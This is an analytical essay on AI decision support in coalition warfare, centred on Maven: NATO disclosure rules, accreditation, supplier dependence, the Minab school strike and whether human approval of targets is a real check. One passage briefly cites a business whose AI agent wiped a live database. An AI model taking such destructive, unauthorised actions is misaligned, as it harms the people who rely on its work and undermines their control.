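Foreign disclosure is the official process for deciding what information a country may release to another. Suppose an American reconnaissance aircraft detects a new enemy radar, and a Dutch battle manager is planning a tanker flight that would pass near it. An analyst first gives the report on the radar a classification. If the aircraft used a secret method to find the radar, the analyst may mark the report NOFORN, meaning no foreign national may see it, including the Dutch battle manager.

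A foreign disclosure officer must then decide whether the Netherlands may have the radar's position, its type, both or neither. The officer may need to ask the agency that owns the sensor, and may release a shorter version that leaves out how the aircraft found the radar. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025), a website that republishes policy research, blames delays on excessive use of NOFORN, a risk-averse culture and convoluted rules. These can block a release even when American strategy favours it. Personal relationships often make up for the lack of a working procedure, so an ally may get the report through someone's contacts.

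The released report still has to fit the ally's software. The American system might store the radar's position as an ellipse five kilometres long because the measurement is uncertain. If the Dutch system accepts only a single point, its screen will show a dot that could be two kilometres off, with no warning that the position is uncertain.

Finally, the caveats determine who in the Dutch headquarters sees the dot. The Americans might let the headquarters use it to warn aircraft but not to choose targets. The tanker planner would see the dot, but a colleague planning strikes at the next desk would not.

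Any delay matters more for a radar on a truck, which may have moved by the time the dot appears.

Maven's Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature could shorten the wait for the disclosure officer. CSIS, drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, describes it as a central portal that tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partners' networks. Its policy library uses a language model, which could help an officer find the relevant rule in seconds. The tool could also clear routine cases automatically.

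Automation would also multiply any mistakes. An officer who handles 40 requests a day and wrongly releases one in 200 makes about one such mistake every working week. A tool with the same error rate that handles 2,000 requests a day makes ten a day. A cautious agency might therefore let the tool approve only low-risk material, such as weather reports, and send the rest to a person.

Software also can't correct a rule that is too strict. If an analyst marks a harmless report NOFORN, a perfectly accurate tool will withhold it. Officers have a strong reason to be cautious because releasing a secret could end their careers, and if they withhold a warning, they may never learn that an ally needed it. A tool trained on their past decisions would probably learn the same caution.

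Allies also have trouble sharing data that isn't secret. According to Wentling, Lynch said that NATO's 32 members rely on exceptions and workarounds to share even commercial data, such as images bought from satellite companies. He called for new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and release rules. Data access is also a problem within the US military. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, an intelligence official at US Space Command says the hardest part is using AI in the right closed network and giving it access to the material it needs.

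### A recommendation without its reason

Now suppose the disclosure officer refuses to release the radar report to the Dutch. An American planning tool can still use it, and recommends that the tanker take a route 15 minutes longer. The Dutch battle manager sees nothing on the map along the shorter route and can check that the fuel, weather and borders all favour it, so the recommendation looks like a mistake.

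An operator will sometimes be right to think so. Ten recommendations might look wrong to the Dutch crew when eight avoid a secret threat and two come from software faults. The crew would follow two bad plans if it accepted all ten, but it would lose eight good ones, and perhaps a tanker, if it rejected them all. Experience won't help much, because the good and bad recommendations look the same and the crew may never learn the reason for either.

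The Americans could run the tool twice, once with all the data and once with only what the Dutch may see. If both runs give the same route, the Dutch crew can check it properly. If the routes differ, the screen could display a notice that withheld information affected the result, and an American officer with access to that information could confirm that the reason is sound.

But if several recommended routes avoid the same empty area of the map, the Dutch could work out roughly where the radar is and that somebody has found it. A strict disclosure officer might therefore withhold the recommendation as well as the report.

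CSET lists distrust of coalition partners and distrust of the technology as separate obstacles, but here the ally needs both kinds of trust at once. A crew that accepts a route because an American officer vouches for it relies on the officer's honesty and ability to check the software. The crew's own testing is little help. This reliance also makes it harder to say who is responsible if the plan goes wrong. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, raises the same problem about AUKUS, where allies develop AI together under different laws and testing standards.

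### Translating orders

NATO staffs work mainly in English, but many soldiers don't speak it well, and coalitions often include countries outside NATO. Coalitions use interpreters, bilingual officers and standard phrases to communicate. CSET reports that language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field, and sees real-time translation as one of the clear benefits of AI. Translation by AI could be especially useful for long written orders, which a small team of interpreters might need a day to translate.

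One mistranslated word in a short order can matter a great deal. In American air defence, "cease fire" tells a crew to stop shooting but lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to stop those missiles if it can. If a program translates both as "stop shooting", the crew receives a fluent order it has no reason to question and may let a missile hit a friendly aircraft.

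A fixed glossary of approved military terms would prevent many translation errors. A crew could also repeat an order back before acting on it, as pilots do with air traffic controllers, but if the software translates the reply too, it may turn the wrong term back into the right one and hide the mistake. A short code for each emergency order would be safer because it wouldn't need translation.

### How NATO got Maven approved so quickly

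NATO bought Maven during a bad period in transatlantic relations. Freedberg reports in *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* that the alliance's operational headquarters completed the purchase on March 25, 2025, for an undisclosed price, and planned to start using the software within 30 days of announcing the deal. The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO's large command exercises, reports that staff first used Maven in an exercise that May. Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs NATO's Maven task force, called another exercise, Steadfast Duel 2025, the first real test.

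NATO Maven received security accreditation, the formal approval to run a system on a classified network, unusually fast. Initial accreditation took six months and full approval took a year, while CSET says the process can take 18 months in the United States. Full approval came in June 2026, about 15 months after the purchase, so CSET probably counts the year from somewhat after the purchase. The 18 months is also how long American accreditation can take, not an average, so the comparison is between one NATO case and a slow American one.

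Several things probably helped. NATO bought a product that American commands had already used for years, so its security staff were examining working software instead of a design. The system runs on NATO's own servers, so it presumably didn't need separate approval in each of the 32 countries. The alliance also had long-standing rules that let a country limit how its intelligence is used, and the task force could write these into the software. The team was small, with only eight people, and had support from senior leaders. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that NATO's supreme commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, has made "digital lethality" a priority.

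According to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, the team connected 15 existing systems to Maven in less than a year and added software from French, German, Finnish and British companies. By late 2026 NATO Maven had more than 10,000 users. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its missions, can use it, and NATO plans to extend it to the rest of its organisation.

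Accreditation shows that NATO accepts the security risks of running Maven, but neither accreditation nor the number of users shows that its recommendations are good. David told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system while a "frozen middle" of officers at his own level prefers PowerPoint. Officers who work with several countries may have a sensible reason to keep using slides until the data rules work, because a slide is easy to check for secrets and opens on almost any ally's computer. Some officers may also just dislike change.

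### Dependence on Palantir and Washington

Many European politicians worry more about who controls Maven than about whether it works. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir's products within two years. France tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, presented it as a response to Maven and asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions.

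David replies that NATO already has "full sovereignty", because the alliance owns its data, keeps it in its own data centre and controls software updates. These controls address the fear that Palantir or the US government could read NATO's files. They would help less if Palantir stopped supporting the system, because NATO couldn't easily write updates itself. The software would presumably keep running for a while, with unfixed security flaws.

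The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude language model, has made this worry more concrete. Claude had powered Maven's language functions on US classified networks. CSIS explains that in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, and the early results were mixed.

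A dispute between the US government and one company threatened to remove a component from the Pentagon's main decision support system. The Pentagon couldn't replace it quickly. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department had depended on a single AI vendor and that connecting another to classified systems took a lot of work. The order applies to Pentagon work, so it doesn't by itself cover NATO's version. But Palantir supplies both versions, and an ally that had tested a tool with one language model would have to test it again if the model were replaced.

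Doubts about American policy go beyond suppliers. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, says Europeans used to assume that American military AI would stay within principles the allies had agreed. But under the second Trump administration, US policy has put speed first and rejected many regulatory limits. ICDS concludes that European allies must be able to use advanced AI in defence without the United States, and should build a complete European AI industry to support this.

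Governments increasingly describe that goal as sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run and control without relying on a foreign government or company. IBM's *Defense and Intelligence in the AI era*, a survey of leaders from NATO and Five Eyes countries, found that more than two thirds ranked data sovereignty and cybersecurity as top national priorities for making AI resilient. Nearly 60 percent also thought that falling behind adversaries in adopting AI was the greater strategic risk. IBM sells products for both concerns, so the results call for some caution, but it seems realistic that many officials want more control over AI and don't want to delay adopting it until they have that control.

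### A warning from 2020

Before NATO bought any such tools, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI could make it harder for allies to coordinate and to make joint decisions. Coordination could suffer because some allies would lack AI, those with it would hesitate to share sensitive data, and rivals could interfere. Joint decisions could become harder because faster operations would leave governments less time to agree, officials might distrust outputs that nobody could explain, and disinformation could turn allies against each other.

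The warning about data has proved the most accurate. Six years later, a NATO general was still describing workarounds for sharing commercial images. The prediction about unequal access was only partly right. ICDS finds that European countries have adopted military AI unevenly, but a joint purchase gives all 32 members access to the same system. A small country can use Maven at NATO headquarters without building its own system, although it still needs trained people and useful data to contribute.

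Time pressure is a reasonable concern, though NATO hasn't yet had to face it. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. NATO's 32 governments couldn't discuss each strike at that speed. They would have to agree on their limits in advance, which makes accurate caveats more important. That war wasn't a NATO operation, so it can't show how the alliance would cope.

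The shootdown over Kuwait shows that allies can make terrible mistakes even when no enemy deceives them. Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation but no new kind of vulnerability. That fits most of the problems here, which coalitions had before AI and which now unfold faster. The quarrel over suppliers is also familiar from decades of arms sales, but AI tools, unlike fighter aircraft, can lose part of their software when a maker falls out with the Pentagon.

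### One common system, or several that exchange data?

Lynch wants one AI model and one interface for all of NATO's national and commercial partners. The practical case for this is strong. If each of the 32 members built its own tool and connected it to every other, the alliance would need 496 connections, compared with 32 for one shared system. Staff could also move between headquarters without retraining, and a country would have to change a caveat in only one place. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* likewise urges allies to coordinate from the start so that their systems don't diverge.

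If all 32 NATO countries share one system and it misreads a type of radar, they all get the same bad recommendation at once. Countries also have secrets they won't put into any allied system, and some may need to fight without NATO or the United States. A national tool protects them against a dispute in Washington, if they can afford to build and maintain it. France probably can, but Estonia would have to rely on another country's.

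If allies use separate national tools, they need 496 connections between them unless they all agree on a common format. With a common format, each country needs only one connection and can still choose its own software. NATO has used this approach before, in hundreds of standardisation agreements on subjects such as air defence and data formats. Wasser and Wallin (2025) argue in *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone* that allies should lay such foundations now, before a real fight.

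A common format seems the better first step, because NATO will need it whether or not France and others join Maven. It should include the caveats, the uncertainty of each position, the software that produced a label and the age of the data. A simple test would be to send an image of a launcher marked "not for targeting" from Maven to Arcadia, have someone write a report from it, and send the report back. If the launcher appears on Maven's targeting screen, the two systems can exchange data, but not yet safely.

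A format for exchanging data between national tools may suit Asia even better. In *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO*, Mayo, Probasco and Kahn (2026) recommend NATO's quick adoption as a model for Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand. But those four countries have no joint headquarters with its own network and the power to accredit software for all of them. To adopt a shared system as quickly as NATO did, they would first have to decide who owns it, who approves it, and which data each country may see. A common data format would let them begin without settling all of that.

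## Is human approval a real check in war?

Approval is a real check if the person giving it can recognise a bad target and is free to refuse it. The Pentagon says its commanders made every decision to strike in the 2026 war with Iran, but it hasn't published how long they looked at each target, what they could see or how often they refused. The worst known failure, a strike on a primary school in Minab, seems to have begun with an out-of-date record, so a longer look at the same record would probably not have prevented it.

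### From a training range to a war

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test did not go especially well. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the corps then improved the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units, which fired live rounds at practice targets. Developers watched and changed the software in 90-day cycles.

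The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from these exercises, in which the corps matched the performance of the team that handled urgent targets in 2003. At equal output, each target got about a hundredth as much staff time as in 2003.

The older team probably spent much of its time gathering data. If Drew Cukor's estimate of 97 percent applied to that team, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty full-time analysts would still spend only a third as much time analysing each target. Better displays may make up for some of the difference, but tests with practice targets on a range can't show whether a smaller team would recognise a school.

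Army leaders hoped to go further. Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets that units choose and those they dismiss. If a team of 20 split these decisions and worked without breaks, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, with no second opinion.

On March 9, 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. According to the memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Maven will get "stable funding and resourcing". The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, according to CSIS. The new status makes Maven harder to cancel, but it doesn't mean that its recommendations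 have been certified as accurate.

### What the person approves

CSIS and Probasco describe a workflow in which people make several different decisions:

| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in an image | Whether the label is right |
| Target choice | Combines the data and passes the request up the chain of command | Whether the target is lawful and worth attacking |
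| Weapon choice | Ranks the available assets by time, distance and fuel | Which asset to use |
| Order | Carries the order to the unit | Whether to attack now |
| Assessment | Shows images of the result and stores the findings | What the strike hit |

"A human approved it" could refer to any of these decisions. An analyst who confirms that the yellow box contains a large building hasn't confirmed who uses the building. Maven's labels also need checking. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Current versions are probably much better, but the Pentagon hasn't published newer figures showing by how much.

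A force can also merge several approvals into one. Palantir representatives described such an arrangement to Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. A person approves the target, and the software makes the remaining connections between the sensor and the weapon. In one example, the software sends a message over a tactical data link to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile to confirm the attack. The pilot can still refuse, but a pilot who has only coordinates and a few seconds has little reason to do so. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Rozouvan that a human stays in the loop and that armed forces choose how much to automate, within the law.

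The Agent Network adds software to the steps before a target reaches anyone's screen. The Pentagon launched it on June 25, 2026, with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the aim is to put them inside systems such as Maven. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, defines the scope as everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". MeriTalk reports that the agents will support "predictive targeting" under human supervision.

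The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That may well be right in the sense used in weapons policy. But if agents scan 500 sites and show a commander five, they have done most of the selecting in the everyday sense. The commander can reject any of the five but has no way to question why the agents left out the other 495.

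Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports doubts about whether the agents are ready. The software executive Vishal Sikka argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This objection is weaker for an agent that can hand the calculation to an ordinary program. Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, is more worried about supervision and cites a business whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that staff across the department are building their own agents and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

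### Iran, and warnings in two seconds

CSIS says the first day of strikes on Iran had more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air defence targets. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian buildings.

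The clearest reported benefit is faster threat warnings for aircrews, which doesn't involve choosing targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than 80 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a warning that slow could easily arrive after the aircraft had passed a missile battery. Conley said the tool had saved many aircraft, but he gave no count that outsiders can check.

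Sending warnings without waiting for approval makes sense because a false warning usually causes only a detour. But success with cockpit warnings is a poor argument for approving targets faster, because a false target can kill a hundred people. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, tends to conflate warnings with targeting. Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War* (2026) reports that he credited Maven with American successes in Iran and Venezuela and said the company's main concern was to bring American fighters home safely.

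### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes the strike as the deadliest reported in the war. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's.

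The New York Times (2026) reported that the school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, and that its site had once been part of the base. It isn't clear when the school opened there. Futurism, summarising the newspaper's reporting, says that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note that the site was a school. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed the target with Israel's armed forces beforehand.

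A Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, gives the fullest account of Maven's part. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Guard Corps facility and that Maven included it among its recommended sites for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, a case of automation bias if the account is right. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

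Other accounts blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, though this was an opinion rather than a finding. These accounts don't contradict Bloomberg's, because a person can approve a bad recommendation that software has built from a bad record.

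According to Futurism's summary, officials also said the strike was ultimately "human error", regardless of what the inquiry found about AI. That explains little, because if a person approves every strike, every mistaken strike involves human error. It doesn't show whether the database, the software or the training needs fixing.

The companies have said little. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be true in the sense that the software worked as designed, since a program can correctly copy an outdated record onto a new list. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly still part of Maven at the time. According to The Next Web (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had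 played in the strike. If a company can't find out whether its component contributed to a failure, it can't correct the problem.

The US government has moved slowly. On March 7 President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran", ProPublica reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received an independent investigation's findings in April. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said instead that senior officials wanted to wait until after the midterm elections on November 3. The Pentagon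 had still not released the findings by November 26 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

The public doesn't know who approved the target or how long that person spent on it. It also hasn't been established whether the note about the school was visible in Maven, why officers used the old data, or whether Claude handled the record.

### Why targets per day don't give the review time

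The first day's figure of one target struck every 86 seconds is the rate of strikes, not the time spent considering each target. A car factory may finish a car every minute, although each car takes a day to build.

The human time available per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of targets. The staffing numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Time available for each target |
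|---|---|
| One reviewer always on duty, 1,000 targets in a day | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 reviewers always on duty, 1,000 targets in a day | 29 minutes |
| The same 20, with three people checking each target | About 10 minutes per person |
| The same 20, with 500 targets in the first two hours | 5 minutes |
| The same 20, with 800 targets vetted before the war and not checked again | 144 minutes for each of the 200 new targets, none for the other 800 |

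All but the first of these involve the same 20 reviewers, and the review time ranges from zero to more than two hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". He may be right, especially about the opening hours, but he gives no figure, and one can't be calculated from the published strike totals.

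The vetting of the 800 targets before the war resembles what seems to have happened in Minab. The school was a fixed building, so staff could have checked it in the months before the war without rushing. Early vetting gives people more time to think, but the information can go out of date before a strike. When targets are moving, people have fresh information but little time to consider it.

The balance may have changed as the war went on. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Once a force has used up the targets it studied in peacetime, it has to rely more on recent detections. Each target could therefore get less review even if the daily total fell.

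More time helps only if reviewers can check the database against another source. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are civilian buildings that the database lists as military. Reviewers who look only at the database will miss all five, whether they spend two minutes or two hours on each target. If they also compare each record with last week's satellite image and recognise four of the five as civilian, one error remains.

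Speed also raises the risk of a mistaken strike by letting a force hit more targets. If one target in 1,000 is a civilian building that every check misses, a force that strikes 100 targets has about a 10 percent chance of hitting at least one such building, and a force that strikes 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance. To keep the risk the same, a force that strikes ten times as many targets needs checks that let through a tenth as many mistakes per target.

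The Pentagon could answer most of these questions without naming any targets. Maven runs the approval process digitally, so it presumably records when each person opened a file and when they approved it. The most useful figures would be the number of people with the authority to reject a target, the age of the newest evidence on each target when it was approved, and the spread of review times in the busiest hours, because an average alone would hide any files approved within seconds.

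The rejection rate would be useful but hard to interpret. A rate of 1 percent would mean either that the recommendations were excellent or that reviewers weren't looking at them closely. Supervisors could find out which by planting some bad targets, as long as they removed any approved ones before they reached a unit. Approval would be a real check if reviewers caught 19 of 20 planted targets, but close to a formality if they caught only three.

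The last figure would have to be collected after the strike. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Without those checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are making mistakes more or less common.

### Rules written for weapons

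The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, before development and again before fielding. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update that was due in early September and may change these requirements.

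Maven largely falls outside that senior review. The directive treats software that finds, ranks and points out targets as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt as long as an operator selects the target. A planning system on a headquarters computer is even further outside the review because it isn't a weapon. Human approval makes Maven acceptable under the directive and also takes it out of the directive's strictest procedure, but the exemption doesn't require anyone to test whether that approval is any good.

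Britain, Canada and NATO use broader language. The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a British directive from 2024, sets out how to manage the risks of AI throughout defence, so it also applies to decision support. Canada's 2017 defence policy committed its forces to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of capabilities that can exert lethal force, which could be read to include targeting software. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use cover all military AI and call for lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, limits on bias, and the ability to switch a system off.

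These rules apply to Maven more easily than the American directive does, but they don't specify how much human involvement is enough. Under them, an officer who approves a target every ten seconds counts as involved, and a log of the approvals makes the decisions traceable.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text defines autonomous weapons as those that attack without human intervention, it will not cover software that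 only makes recommendations, even if people follow them closely.

Many campaigners and governments prefer "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition, but most versions require the person to understand the likely effects of an attack, have time to consider them and be able to stop the attack. This standard would suit decision support well because it concerns the quality of the decision. But "meaningful" is as hard to measure as "appropriate" without a numerical measure, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

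The ordinary law of war applies to targets that software recommends. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If there is doubt about whether a school or house is being used for military action, they must presume that it isn't. Britain and Canada have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The word "feasible" gives commanders some discretion, which software may reduce. A commander could argue that there was no time to compare 1,000 targets with a current map of schools when the work took a staff several weeks, but that argument is much weaker if software can do it in a minute.

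### Where to put the control

In March 2026 Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds. There is a serious case for this approach, because a named officer is answerable for each attack and software that does the searching could leave that officer more time to think. CSIS similarly argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Whether it does depends on whether commanders use the time they save to examine each target for longer or to strike more targets. The first day in Iran suggests that much of that time went into striking more.

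Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Feldstein adds that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can cause outsized damage. The Minab case supports Feldstein's argument better than the witnesses' argument. There is no public evidence that the approver was rushed, but there is good evidence that an error in one database passed through everything built on it.

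A third approach would exercise much of the control before the fight, through orders, limits and tests. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, writing for the Washington Institute, stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine. Commanders could make that easier by deciding some of the questions in advance. For example, an order might forbid any strike on a fixed site without an image from the past week and a check against maps of schools and hospitals. The software would then hold back any target that didn't meet both requirements.

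The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the Minab school strike. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and recheck planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike.

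These are sensible changes, and software suits this kind of checking because it can recheck a thousand records every night. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst resolves a flag and nobody changes the original record, the same building can return to the list next month. Analysts who see dozens of false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing every flag.

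Rules set in advance also work less well for a missile launcher that appears on a road beside a bus for ten minutes. Nobody can write an order for every such case, so the person who approves the attack has to look at the road. Fixed sites may make up most of the first day's targets in a war like this one. For those, an hour of human attention is probably more useful weeks earlier, when somebody can still call an analyst and ask what the building is now. Lewis notes that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.
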